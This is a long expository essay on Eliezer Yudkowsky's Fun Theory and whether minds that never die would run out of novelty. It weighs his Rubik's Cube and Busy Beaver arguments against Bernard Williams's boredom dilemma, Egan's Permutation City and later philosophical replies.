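# Would immortal minds run out of fun? Yudkowsky's Fun Theory and the supply of novelty

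## The question and the texts that raise it

Fun Theory is the name Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave to his attempt to work out how much enjoyment is available to minds that do not die. Its central question is whether a mind that lives for a million years and keeps getting smarter would run out of new things to enjoy. Yudkowsky thought it need not, and argued this first in an essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), and then at much greater length in the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009.

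Philosophers had taken up the question before Yudkowsky, and Bernard Williams's argument from the 1970s that an endless life would become tedious is still the best-known opposing argument. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was writing for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to get past the limits of the human body and mind. Many of them took seriously a future in which nobody ages, people copy their minds into computers, and anyone can redesign their own brain. People in such a future would have more time to get bored, and they would also have new and rather alarming ways to get rid of boredom.

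### The fears behind the 2002 essay

Yudkowsky dated his essay *Singularity Fun Theory* 25 January 2002, when he was working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" here means the point at which minds smarter than humans come into existence and the future becomes very hard to predict. The essay opens with a list of questions that he had evidently heard many times, which he called the "classical transhumanist anxieties".

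The simplest worry is that over ten thousand years, or a million, we would run out of fun. Another is that a smarter mind is better at recognizing when a new problem is really an old one, so a very smart mind might come to see all problems as basically the same and tire of them. One reader of *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky's later post on the same subject, described how this could happen. You solve a problem, then every problem of that class, then the other classes, and eventually you notice that all the classes belong to one big class called "problems", after which a new problem holds little excitement. Perhaps, too, each equal step up in fun requires exponentially more intelligence, so that even a mind that never stops growing gains less and less fun from each increase in intelligence.

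Another fear is that self-knowledge would take the fun out of everything. Yudkowsky explained it with two borrowed words. "Autopotent" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a mind that can fully inspect and fully modify itself. "Sphexishness" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for mechanical repetition, after the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the story, the wasp leaves her prey at the mouth of her burrow and goes in to look around. If someone moves the prey a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, however many times the experimenter repeats this. Unlike the wasp, humans get bored, and Yudkowsky treated boredom as an alarm that goes off when we notice ourselves acting like her.

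He suggested imagining a person called Carol who has to carry out by hand every elementary step of a computation that is a superintelligence having fun. Carol will quickly get bored, because she sees only the endlessly repeating steps and none of the enjoyment they add up to. An autopotent mind can also look at its own steps whenever it likes, so why isn't it in Carol's position?

Some items on the list troubled him less, such as whether people would need artificial danger to enjoy themselves. He was happy for the emotions that go with personal risk, including the fear of snakes, to disappear along with the risks. He took the worry about altruism more seriously, since in a safe enough world nobody ever gets to rescue a person they love. His tentative answer was that people could still help each other win things they badly wanted, for instance in large and complicated social games.

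If the main fears are right, an immortal has two ways left of avoiding misery, and Yudkowsky wanted neither. One is wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain or reward system, with no activity that earns it. *Fun Theory*, by lincolnquirk and Multicore on the forum LessWrong, describes the outcome as eternal bliss and no other experiences. In 2002 Yudkowsky gave the example of a person living in a computer, who could eat a million bags of virtual potato chips without gaining weight. He already considered this "very philosophically unenlightened". Worse still would be to switch on the sensation of good taste with nothing to taste, or to skip taste and stimulate the pleasure centre. Taken to the limit, wireheading produces orgasmium, matter or minds arranged only to feel maximal pleasure.

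The other solution is to keep the activity and remove the boredom. You could then spend a thousand years carving table legs and enjoy all of it.

### What Yudkowsky set out to show

Yudkowsky defended a narrower claim than his title suggests. He wanted to show one kind of fun that never runs out and that involves neither of those escapes. He called his definition "a sufficient rather than a necessary" one, meaning that other kinds of fun may exist and some may be better. If the worry is that every possible future for an immortal mind ends in tedium or in tampering, one future that ends in neither is enough to answer it. His candidate was the solving of complex new problems by a mind that cares about the parts and stages of the work as well as the result.

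Yudkowsky still wanted a great deal from this candidate. It had to supply "an infinite amount of fun, given infinite time", without each additional amount of fun requiring exponentially more computing power. It also had to be "philosophically acceptable", which he explained mostly by ruling out minds whose sense of novelty had been drugged or whose sense of repetition had been switched off. He appealed to what we intuitively recognise as fun and did not go much deeper. A reader who sees nothing wrong with a drugged sense of novelty will therefore not feel the problem that the essay solves, and several such readers turned up later.

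Yudkowsky also admitted that the theory was at an early stage and that he had no full mathematical treatment of it. The whole discussion assumed that future minds would keep some part of the human mental design indefinitely, which he acknowledged made it "rather shaky". He thought that if there turned out to be an objective morality, both the concept of fun and the essay might be irrelevant.

### Peer and the table legs

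The table legs come from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which people can have themselves scanned and go on living as software "Copies". In *Attempting Immortality*, the literary scholar Ross Farnell (2000) points out that Copies have to buy their immortality. Computing time costs money, so even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than ordinary life, and the poor run slower still. Peer, one of the poor, began as a man named David Hawthorne. He has withdrawn from the outside world and now rewrites his own mind as he pleases.

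In the scene that Yudkowsky quotes, Peer has made 162,329 table legs, which he keeps in a warehouse next to his workshop. He can think of nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Before woodwork, he read the library's higher mathematics texts and added several important results to group theory. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, and before that, he spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction. He found each pursuit absorbing while it lasted. His "exoself", software that sits outside his mind and adjusts it, causes him to change pursuits.

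Egan, at least in his early work, was Yudkowsky's favourite science fiction author, and *Permutation City* was his favourite of those early books. Yudkowsky found this passage "utterly horrifying". He wrote in *Complex Novelty* that if this was all the future had to offer, he didn't know whether he could bring himself to try, and he wasn't surprised that so few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He told readers they could take the whole series as his reply to Egan.

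Yudkowsky had three complaints. First, Peer had altered himself to find the carving worthwhile. If you allow that, Yudkowsky argued, you might as well alter yourself to adore Tic-Tac-Toe, or lie on a pillow as a limbless, eyeless blob having fantastic orgasms. Second, Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he had not learned from the earlier ones, and a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time". Third, the scene seems to imply that a person who has done some group theory, written some operas and solved consciousness has used up the whole of "Fun Space" down to the level of table legs. Fun space is Yudkowsky's name for the set of all activities that a given mind could enjoy without being bored. His main argument is about how large it is and how it grows as the mind does.

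A commenter under the post read the novel differently and thought Peer had not run out of things to do. On this reading, the exoself picks tasks at random, and the table legs happen to come after a run of more demanding ones. The text supports the commenter. Egan writes that the exoself imposes new vocations at random intervals and that, statistically, the next one is overdue. Peer might just as well have gone from table legs to opera. So even inside the novel, the scene is poor evidence that fun space is small, and it is no evidence that fun space is large. Because the exoself can make anything engrossing, Peer's enjoyment of an activity doesn't show how much the activity offers or what else was left to do.

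A later commenter, who had taken an online name from the character, went further and defended Peer's method. For most of the book, Peer believes he has unlimited time and computing power. He also believes that an experience is worth nothing if someone has already had exactly the same one. Given those beliefs, hopping at random between anything that could remotely count as fun is a sensible plan, because it will eventually cover all of the fun space he can reach. The commenter did not share Peer's belief about repeated experiences, and agreed with Yudkowsky that the plan is bad for anybody with finite time and resources. Others in the thread accepted the scene as Yudkowsky described it but saw nothing horrifying in it, because Peer really does get ultimate satisfaction from carving if he has wired himself to.

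Neither reading of the scene answers the first complaint, that Peer's contentment is manufactured, or resolves a problem Farnell sees in the character. By the end of the novel, Peer regards himself as a series of people joined by the faintest thread of memory, and Farnell thinks he has crossed the line between changing oneself and dying. If Farnell is right, Peer is a doubtful example of one mind staying amused forever.

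### The Fun Theory Sequence

The series began nearly seven years after the essay. Its opening post, "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", appeared on 17 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to a later summary on LessWrong, *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, he tried in the post to answer questions about eternal boredom that people usually raise and then leave unanswered. He also argued that we picture utopia wrongly, because we imagine the moment of hearing the good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") instead of an ordinary day ten years later.

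GreaterWrong, which mirrors LessWrong, lists "High Challenge" as following on 19 December and "Complex Novelty" on 20 December. Yudkowsky published an index post, "The Fun Theory Sequence", on 25 January 2009. The next day he condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for anyone trying to imagine a world where people might want to live. The posts later moved to LessWrong. The 2002 essay now has a note at the top saying that the Sequence has made it obsolete.

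The series covers far more than the essay did. Two of the thirty-one laws concern novelty, one on the supply of new experience and one on how fast people should get smarter. Most of the others concern different subjects, such as bodies and senses, doing things for oneself, having real influence in a small community, and not being overshadowed by vastly superior beings.

### Orwell's complaint and the argument from boredom

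Yudkowsky gives fun this much attention partly because of a George Orwell essay, which he cites as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". Orwell published it in the magazine *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943). He begins with the Christmas dinner in *A Christmas Carol*, arguing that the Cratchits are convincingly happy because they are poor and Christmas comes once a year. He says every attempt to describe permanent happiness has failed. H. G. Wells abolished war, dirt and disease in his utopias, but Orwell thinks hardly anyone wants to live in them. Jonathan Swift attacked human society effectively in the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels*, but the Houyhnhnms, the reasonable horses he invented as beings to admire, are in Orwell's view "remarkably dreary creatures". Orwell finds the usual portrayals of the Christian Heaven no more successful.

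Orwell argued that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't even imagine it, except by contrast. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood instead of happiness, and should not try to predict the future in detail.

Yudkowsky accepted the complaint but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Eutopia is Scary*, a post in the series, he blamed the dullness on authors who want their perfect society to look comforting and safe. He argued that Benjamin Franklin, if brought to our century, would find much of it better than his own but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A better future should affect us similarly, and a writer who leaves that out ends up with a society as dull as that of the Houyhnhnms. The coldness towards utopias has lasted. In *Why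 Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky looked for enthusiasm about designing them and mostly found people asking why anyone would want to.

Yudkowsky thought the question had practical consequences. In a passage from the index post that lincolnquirk and Multicore reproduce, he says that if nobody can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work towards one. He also says that conservatives routinely use the prospect of endless boredom as a "knockdown argument" against research on longer lifespans, cryonics and transhumanism as a whole. He thought Fun Theory was useful in religious debate too, because if you can say how a benevolent designer would have arranged the world, you can see that nobody arranged this one that way.

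Rebutting the boredom argument is a different task from motivating people. The rebuttal only has to show that some acceptable and inexhaustible kind of fun exists, even if we would find it baffling to watch. Orwell's evidence doesn't contradict that, since it concerns what writers have managed to describe and what readers enjoy reading about. Yudkowsky had already made this point in *Singularity Fun Theory*, where he told authors that they still could not write stories of everyday life after the Singularity that present-day humans would experience as fun, because our emotions are adapted to a hostile universe. But a future that nobody can enjoy imagining will not motivate anyone, and by 2009 he was advising authors on how to write about the future. He was still somewhat cautious, writing in *31 Laws of Fun* that a real future might abolish pain entirely or change people so that they no longer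 mind being unnecessary, but that a story for human readers can do neither.

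## Yudkowsky's case that fun does not run out

Yudkowsky proposed solving complex new problems as a source of endless fun. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he added that each problem should break down into subproblems, and those into smaller ones, so that there is something to discover on several levels. His argument then depends on whether a mind that never stops learning would run out of such problems.

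### The first cube and the second

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. *Complex Novelty* lists what a first scrambled cube can teach a person of ordinary human intelligence who has never seen anything like it. The person learns to look for "operators", sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place. The person also learns about parity, an evenness or oddness that no legal turn can change, and so about impossibility, because no sequence of turns will solve a cube with the wrong parity. Yudkowsky learned some of this as a child. He worked on and off for months at a cube he had found among some toys, then tried the method in a library book and discovered that someone had taken the cube apart and put it back together in an impossible position.

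The second scrambled cube may still be hard enough to enjoy, but the shock of novelty is gone. A larger or four-dimensional cube might have a few extra secrets to discover, though Yudkowsky doubts they are as basic as parity. You can get a little more out of the ordinary cube by inventing a new game for it, such as one where somebody scrambles it by just a few turns and you have to reverse exactly those turns.

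Yudkowsky concludes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun". An insight makes later problems easier, and a deep insight makes many of them easier. On this reasoning alone, the smartest minds would have the least fun, because they learn fastest. He jokes that Egan's table-leg carver should make himself stupid enough to find every leg a new challenge.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky thinks that as a mind improves, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others go from impossible to very difficult. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human, but they can't understand a Rubik's Cube, so they miss the fun of solving one. Some insights also depend on earlier ones. For example, solving the cube first makes it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

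A smarter mind tires faster of any particular problem. A superhuman mind would see the four-dimensional cube, a new puzzle to a human, as one it has already solved. Yudkowsky claims that such a mind also has problems of its own, and that these outnumber the ones it has lost.

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on a comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which he judged informally. It seemed to him, "on the whole", that humans have more ways of having fun, and that the difference is greater than brain size alone would suggest. Few people would dispute that humans have more. But humans also have far more ways of having fun now than in the Stone Age, with no comparable change in the brain, so culture and technology must explain a good part of the difference between the species. Two species are also weak evidence of a trend, and we can't use the comparison to work out how much fun the next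 increase in intelligence would add.

### How fast the supply has to grow

In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that our experience as a species seems to show that fun space grows exponentially when intelligence grows linearly. He admitted that he had no mathematics to demonstrate this, but he could say for certain that the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of description allowed, since N binary digits can spell out 2^N different descriptions. This is the number of problems somebody could write down, which may be far more than a given mind could understand or enjoy.

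By 2008 Yudkowsky had narrowed his count to problems between trivial and impossible. He also accepted that many problems of similar difficulty teach the same lesson, so that solving one spoils the others. The remaining supply might grow at what he called a "ridiculously tiny rate like N-squared", compared with 2^N for all the problems a brain can represent. When N is 100, N² is ten thousand and 2^N is a number with 31 digits. Yudkowsky thought that even growth at the N² rate would provide more fun than a mind could handle in the time it could bear to spend at one level. If anything, he expected such minds to feel some regret at having to move on with nearly all of their current fun space unexplored.

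Yudkowsky never says exactly what N is. In 2^N it seems to be the length of a problem's description, but in N² it has to measure something about the mind, perhaps brain size, and the post does not connect the two. So N² is an example of slow growth, not an estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows how a slowly growing mind could at first use up enjoyable problems faster than it gains them, yet never run out. Suppose a mind at level N has N² enjoyable problems in total, including those it has already used, so rising one level adds 2N + 1. The mind starts at N = 200 with 40,000 unused problems and uses 500 between one rise and the next. The first rise adds only 401, so the stock of unused problems shrinks. It reaches its low of 37,500 when N is 250. Every later rise adds more than 500, so the stock grows from then on.

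However, the supply stays ahead only while N keeps rising. If growth stops at 250, the remaining 37,500 problems run out after another 75 periods. A mind that starts at N = 100 runs out just before its 37th rise, even though it never stops growing. The result also depends on how quickly minds use up problems. If smarter minds get through them faster, as Yudkowsky says they do, a mind that uses 3N problems per step will eventually exhaust a supply that adds only 2N + 1. An exponential supply would easily keep up. Yudkowsky's retreat to N² made his claim about growth easier to believe, but it also made the outcome depend on how fast minds learn.

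### The Busy Beaver argument

Yudkowsky also considered how the supply of novelty might run out. Perhaps there are only so many insights as deep as parity. People would learn those, then the shallower ones, until the only new things left to learn were facts like 845 times 109 is 92,105. He answered that any list of the deep insights known today must be finite, and that nobody is entitled to call it complete. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether deep insights would run out.

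Yudkowsky needed an endless series of things to think about in which a mind would learn something new from each one. An infinite supply of different things is not enough. The commenter who had borrowed Peer's name pointed out that a mind with infinite computing resources could contemplate the number 1 for a year, then 2 for a year, then 3, and so on forever, and rightly called this a degenerate example. Yudkowsky looked for a better series in the theory of computation.

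A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. The table's size depends on how many "states" the machine has. If every machine with N states and two symbols starts on a blank tape, some will run forever and the rest will eventually halt. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the largest number of steps any of the halting machines takes.

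No program can compute BB(N) for every N. If one could, you could tell whether any machine ever halts by running it for BB(N) steps and seeing whether it stopped. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method for this exists. It also follows that BB(N) eventually outgrows every function a program can compute.

Yudkowsky took this growth as a sign that every additional Turing machine does something "new and interesting". A mind with unlimited time could watch all the machines run, and for each N it would eventually see the champion halt. It would then have something like an endless sequence of insights, none of them contained in its earlier insights or in any general summary. He called the argument suggestive, not conclusive, and admitted that nobody could carry out the exercise unless reality worked as it does in Egan's novels.

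By 2008, mathematicians had proved the first four Busy Beaver values (1, 6, 21 and 107) and believed that the fifth, BB(5), was 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) confirms that value with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

BB(6) is still unknown. The lower bound Yudkowsky gave, about 2.5 × 10^2879, was the record at the time. By 2022 the record had more digits than there are atoms in the cosmos, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page now gives a bound from June 2025, which is above 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). The new bound uses three towers. The first has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. On 30 October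 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent ones once.

The work on BB(5) also lets us check Yudkowsky's remark about new behaviour, which is wrong for most machines. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the five-state machines end up repeating one pattern while drifting along the tape. General methods settled all but 13 machines, and ten of those belong to two closely related families. As with the Rubik's Cube, a modest number of insights solved a huge number of puzzles, in this case 181 million.

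But the number of machines that need individual proofs grows. There are about 33 billion six-state machines to examine, and by 2025 the same volunteers had needed about 2,000 individual proofs, with more than a thousand machines still undecided. That is about as tiny a share of the total as 13 was, but roughly 150 times as many problems. This growth supports Yudkowsky's case better than his own remark does.

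One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, is equivalent to a question about a list of numbers that starts with 8. Each even number n is followed by 3n/2 and each odd n by (3n − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic calculation suggests that this almost certainly never happens, but nobody has proved it. The question resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture, and Blanchard and colleagues say that no five-state machine led to a problem of this kind.

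Yudkowsky overstated the uncertainty when he wrote that you will never know for certain that you have found the champion for a given N, since the champions are known for every N up to 5. But no single method can find the champion for every N. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, reported a machine with 230 states that halts only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, contain a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, it cannot establish the value of BB(230). Stronger axioms would still leave some values unprovable. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) newsletter describes a 493-state machine whose behaviour one such stronger system cannot determine.

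A mind that wanted to keep going would therefore have to find new principles repeatedly. The analogy with inexhaustible insight holds up well here, but it gives no reason to think the new principles would be deep in the way parity is, or that anyone would enjoy finding them.

### Why the mind has to care

An endless supply of problems is useless to a mind that doesn't care about them. In 2002 Yudkowsky asked whether abstract problems alone could keep people interested for a million years. He began his answer by discussing food.

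Evolution attached pleasure to whatever helped our ancestors survive. Fat tastes better than lettuce because it was more valuable fifty thousand years ago. The basic tastes combine with smells and textures, so there are far more possible meals than taste preferences. But the number of meals is finite, and an immortal would eventually try them all. Connecting the pleasure of eating to an alien sense in a virtual world would not help unless that sense was more complex than taste. Yudkowsky also complained that eating no longer involves any achievement, as it did when people had to hunt or gather their food. He suspected that we tolerate so much repetition at meals only because our ancestors had to eat every day.

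Yudkowsky wanted to keep the way pleasure is organised in eating. We enjoy the smell, the taste, the chewing and the swallowing, rather than getting a single burst of pleasure in proportion to the calories. He proposed giving future minds a similar drive for solving problems, which is what he meant by emotional involvement. It would reward the subtasks as well as the final solution, and the pleasant tension would rise as each subgoal came closer. To prevent mechanical repetition, he ruled out rewards for steps so simple that they come from a small fixed set, and he required the whole task to keep producing new knowledge. He thought social emotions could work similarly, in games with many players and increasingly complicated rules.

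Yudkowsky then called emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of new problems both "necessary and sufficient" for inexhaustible, acceptable fun. He had at first promised only a sufficient condition, and the essay does not show that this one is necessary.

### Invented puzzles and arbitrary drives

One reader of *Complex Novelty* doubted that the supply of novelty contained much worth having. Once people can copy insights from brain to brain, this reader argued, an insight will count as new only if nobody has had it, and there may not be enough natural problems for everybody. That leaves puzzles invented to keep people busy, and the reader couldn't see why solving the n-th of those was better than making the n-th table leg. Another reader asked what use knowing BB(254) would be, and found an eternity of useless theorems more horrifying than orgasmium. A third wondered whether a professional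 golfer's paradise would be golf over astronomical distances. Someone replied that theorists of game design often explain the fun in games as learning, so the idea may be less peculiar to mathematicians than it looks.

Yudkowsky granted in the post that studying slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time might not sound like an adventure. Hundreds of people, most of them without academic jobs, have since joined the hunt for Busy Beavers, so some people evidently enjoy such work, at least for a few years. Yudkowsky also said that he had so far dealt only with novelty, which is one of several dimensions of fun. When a reader asked how fun would differ from wireheading if it changed nothing in the outside world, he asked in turn what happens when you reach the borders of reality and nothing external is left to affect. He said that our lives will be empty if we cannot take "joy in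 the merely internal".

This is a good answer to the demand that everything be useful, because usefulness has to end in something that people want for its own sake. But it doesn't explain why a puzzle is more worth wanting for its own sake than a table leg. To explain that, Yudkowsky has to return to learning. On his account, a puzzle is better than a leg that teaches you nothing only if the puzzle teaches you something new, and most puzzles in a randomly generated stock could easily fail to do that.

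Yudkowsky has a stronger reply to the fear that a very smart mind would see all problems as the same. People tire of the Rubik's Cube because they have a method that solves it. Knowing that it belonged to the class of "puzzles" would not have spoiled their first solve. Since no single method can determine whether every Turing machine halts, even a superintelligence could put all problems in one class and still not know how to solve the next one. Whether it would find that problem exciting depends on what emotions it has.

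Those emotions would be partly a matter of design, so Yudkowsky conceded in 2002 that a drive to solve Rubik's Cubes instead of eating is "still arbitrary when viewed at a sufficiently high level". He replied that our present desires, such as our taste for fat, are both arbitrary and repetitive, so a mind with an arbitrary taste for endless novelty would at least be an improvement. He thought nobody could yet know whether the arbitrariness could be removed.

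The concession weakens Yudkowsky's case against Peer. He had objected that Peer altered himself to find carving worthwhile, but his own immortals may alter themselves to find new problems worthwhile. The remaining difference is that the immortals keep learning and Peer does not. If you don't already think that learning makes a life better, the argument gives you little reason to prefer the immortals' lives.

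### A formal model of fun

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to supply some of the missing mathematics. They define a function, fun(mind, info), that takes one string encoding a mind and another encoding some information. It returns true only if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and at least one of two other conditions holds. The first, which they call novelty fun, is that the mind has never turned this information into knowledge before. The second, process fun, is that the mind enjoys working the information out, whether or not it has done so before.

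A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler could have only process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because he already knew the result from Euclid, who had proved it some two thousand years earlier. Washing the dishes normally provides neither kind of fun.

Fun space can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information. It is infinite if "true" appears in the table infinitely often. "This we cannot prove", Ziesche and Yampolskiy write. For humans, the question is whether every human mind's row contains infinitely many trues, or formally, whether |{y : fun(x, y) = true}| = ∞ for every human mind x. They have no formal answer to that either, but think it almost certain that some human minds do not have access to infinite fun. They are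 more optimistic about enhanced minds, which might run out of process fun as old challenges became easy, but should have more novelty fun than we do because of their greater intelligence, longer lives and new senses.

Read literally, however, the definition counts every new piece of information that a mind can absorb as fun, so the mind that contemplates 1, then 2, then 3, and so on would have infinite fun after all. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say elsewhere in the paper that people find plenty of new things boring, but the formula has no condition that excludes them. Yudkowsky tried to state such a condition when he wrote about insights and lessons, but he never made it precise.

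Peer also has more fun under this formula than Yudkowsky allowed. If Peer enjoys the process of carving, every further table leg counts as process fun. Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept this kind of result, remarking that a wireheaded mind could find uninterrupted dishwashing continuous fun. Their function doesn't include Yudkowsky's requirement that the fun be philosophically acceptable.

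## The case that novelty runs out, or is not needed

### Williams's dilemma

No number of new problems will help an immortal who has stopped caring about them. Bernard Williams thought every immortal human would end up this way. His paper "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her. Williams gives her age as 342 and says she has been 42 for three hundred years. Nothing gives her joy any more, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose of the elixir and dies.

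Williams explained Makropulos's trouble by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as those for food or medicine, are for things you want if you go on living. You can want painkillers for as long as you are alive and still want your life to end. A categorical desire gives you a reason to stay alive, as the wish to finish a novel might. Williams thought everything that could make sense to a woman of Makropulos's character had already happened to her, which left her with no categorical desires.

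For everybody else, the argument becomes a dilemma. Your character limits what you can care about, so if it stays the same forever, you eventually run out of things that could keep you going. If it changes enough for new things to matter, you escape boredom. But in *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) read Williams as assuming that you remain the same person only while a stable set of categorical desires gives you reason to keep living. On that assumption, the person enjoying eternity would no longer be you.

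This objection applies especially to Yudkowsky's immortals, because they avoid boredom by outgrowing what they used to enjoy. He came closest to a reply in *Continuous Improvement*, a post from January 2009. He can't imagine a version of himself the size of a galaxy, but he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. His wish to live forever is just the sum of those wishes. On this view, each self needs a reason to become the next one, not a single desire that lasts a million years. Williams could accept this and still deny that the eventual being is Yudkowsky.

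*In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky posted a week later, offers a better reply. He suggests that a mind should never tire of its most general activities, such as learning from evidence or valuing other sentient beings, and should look for novelty in more specific ones. A character made of such general commitments could stay fixed without running out of things to care about. But it would be rather thin, and millions of people could share it, so it is doubtful that preserving it would preserve you.

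Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin are sceptical that identity needs a stable set of desires, but they mostly argue that someone with a fixed character need not run out of projects. They think Williams and his followers wrongly picture our projects as a large but fixed stock of library books. New diseases appear while researchers are curing the old ones, and by the time an immortal had read every good novel on a list, people would have written enough for another. They add that some pleasures bear repeating, and quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

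The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined an immortal who, after a million years of maths, meets an unsolved problem and thinks "so what?" Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this treats an activity as a source of information that can run out. Nobody says that they have had many friends and have now got all they can from friendship. The reply also counts against Yudkowsky, who measured novelty by the lessons a mind has left to learn.

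Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish Makropulos's condition, having nothing left to care about, from the boredom of someone who cares about plenty but never starts because there will always be time later. A "medical immortal", who never ages or falls ill but can still die in an accident, should not have the second problem. One estimate they cite puts such a person's average lifespan at 5,775 years. Even people who could not die would have to see the pyramids before they crumbled and a child's first steps when they happened. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin set this "true immortality" aside as something humans can't reasonably hope for, but it is harder to set aside for transhumanists who expect to keep backup copies of their minds.

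They make a good case that boredom isn't inevitable, and three hundred years seems a short time to exhaust life. But they mostly ask why anyone would assume things run out, and their examples, water and friendship, come from lives of less than a century.

The philosopher August Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, takes a middle position. Gorman keeps the library but limits yours to the pursuits you could take a real interest in. You may go to the opera again and again to share your grandmother's passion and never come to like it, and needing a new interest doesn't give you one. Simple pleasures are no substitute, because a deep enough boredom spoils those too. Still, a painter who always wants to paint her best picture so far has a project she need never finish, and she might find endless ways to pursue it. So some people could escape boredom in theory, but a few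 decades of life can't tell you whether you are one of them. Calculating the odds doesn't help either, because if you have a 97 per cent chance of an infinitely good outcome and a 3 per cent chance of an infinitely bad one, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Gorman's warning is most persuasive if the choice is irreversible. Makropulos could stop taking the elixir, and immortals who are free to die can live on and find out whether boredom sets in. Gorman also assumes that we can't choose our interests, but an autopotent mind could make itself love opera. That would give it more to enjoy, though by Peer's method, to which Yudkowsky objected.

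### Minds of fixed size, and the end of growth

Another argument is arithmetical and doesn't depend on the immortal's temperament. If the complete state of a mind, including its memories, fits into n bits, the mind has at most 2^n possible states. After 2^n changes of state, it must have been in some state twice, and over infinite time it must return to at least one state infinitely often. A changing environment can keep the mind from repeating its states in a fixed cycle, but can't add to the states it could be in.

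This rules out endless novelty for a mind of fixed size, but it has no bearing on any ordinary length of time. A mind of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 states, and at a billion billion states per second it would need more than 10^275 years to go through them. It would run out of states that differ in any way it cares about long before that. A mind could also avoid exact repetition with little extra memory. It could add one bit each time its age doubled and use the extra space to keep count of its age. It would then never be in the same state twice, but its life might be no more interesting.

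Yudkowsky had already assumed that minds would grow, so the argument applies to him only if growth has to stop. In *Continuous Improvement* he concedes that the known laws of physics rule out living forever for several reasons, but he keeps "a shred of reasonable hope" that our physics is wrong in exactly the way that would allow it. If it isn't, the question is how long a good life can last in a universe with limited resources.

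Yudkowsky considers whether a mind could improve its life fast enough to outpace the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to get used to improvements and feel no happier than before. People tend to notice proportional differences, so they may need their lives to improve by some percentage every year. Using invented figures for the neurotransmitters involved, he calculated that an orgasm that got 10 per cent better every year would collapse into a black hole in less than 1,200 years.

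His more general calculation assumes that fun grows with the cube of brain size and that we demand 2 per cent more of it each year. After about 350 years we need a thousand times as much fun, and so a brain ten times as large. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, which allows eighty tenfold enlargements, or about 28,000 years. He seems to have started from a brain of a single atom. A human brain already has about 10^26 atoms, which leaves room for fifty-four enlargements, or about 19,000 years.

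The result depends heavily on how much fun a bigger brain makes possible. In *Singularity Fun Theory* Yudkowsky had thought that fun space grows exponentially with intelligence. If it doubled with every fixed addition to the brain, one addition every 35 years would provide the 2 per cent. Minds that grow by a fixed amount at a time could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, and could have children too. If both brains and population grow steadily, total demand rises with the square of time. Yudkowsky thought that a civilization expanding at the speed of light could meet even demand that rose with the cube. A commenter pointed out that, on current physics, the information that fits into a sphere grows only with the square of its radius, because anything denser becomes a black hole. That is still just enough to meet the demand from steadily growing brains and population.

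So Yudkowsky can promise fun only for a limited time, somewhere between a few thousand years and the remaining life of the universe, depending on how much improvement people insist on.

### Egan's notebook

Greg Egan disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether some insights require a larger or better-designed brain. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky argues that they do, that humans are not the upper limit, and that there probably isn't one. He suspected that Egan believed the reverse, and *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) confirms this. Egan reasons from Turing completeness, which means that any computer with a few basic operations can carry out any calculation that another computer can. His 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac did, except react to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds. Billion-year-old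 aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but with enough patience "and a very large notebook" we could understand it.

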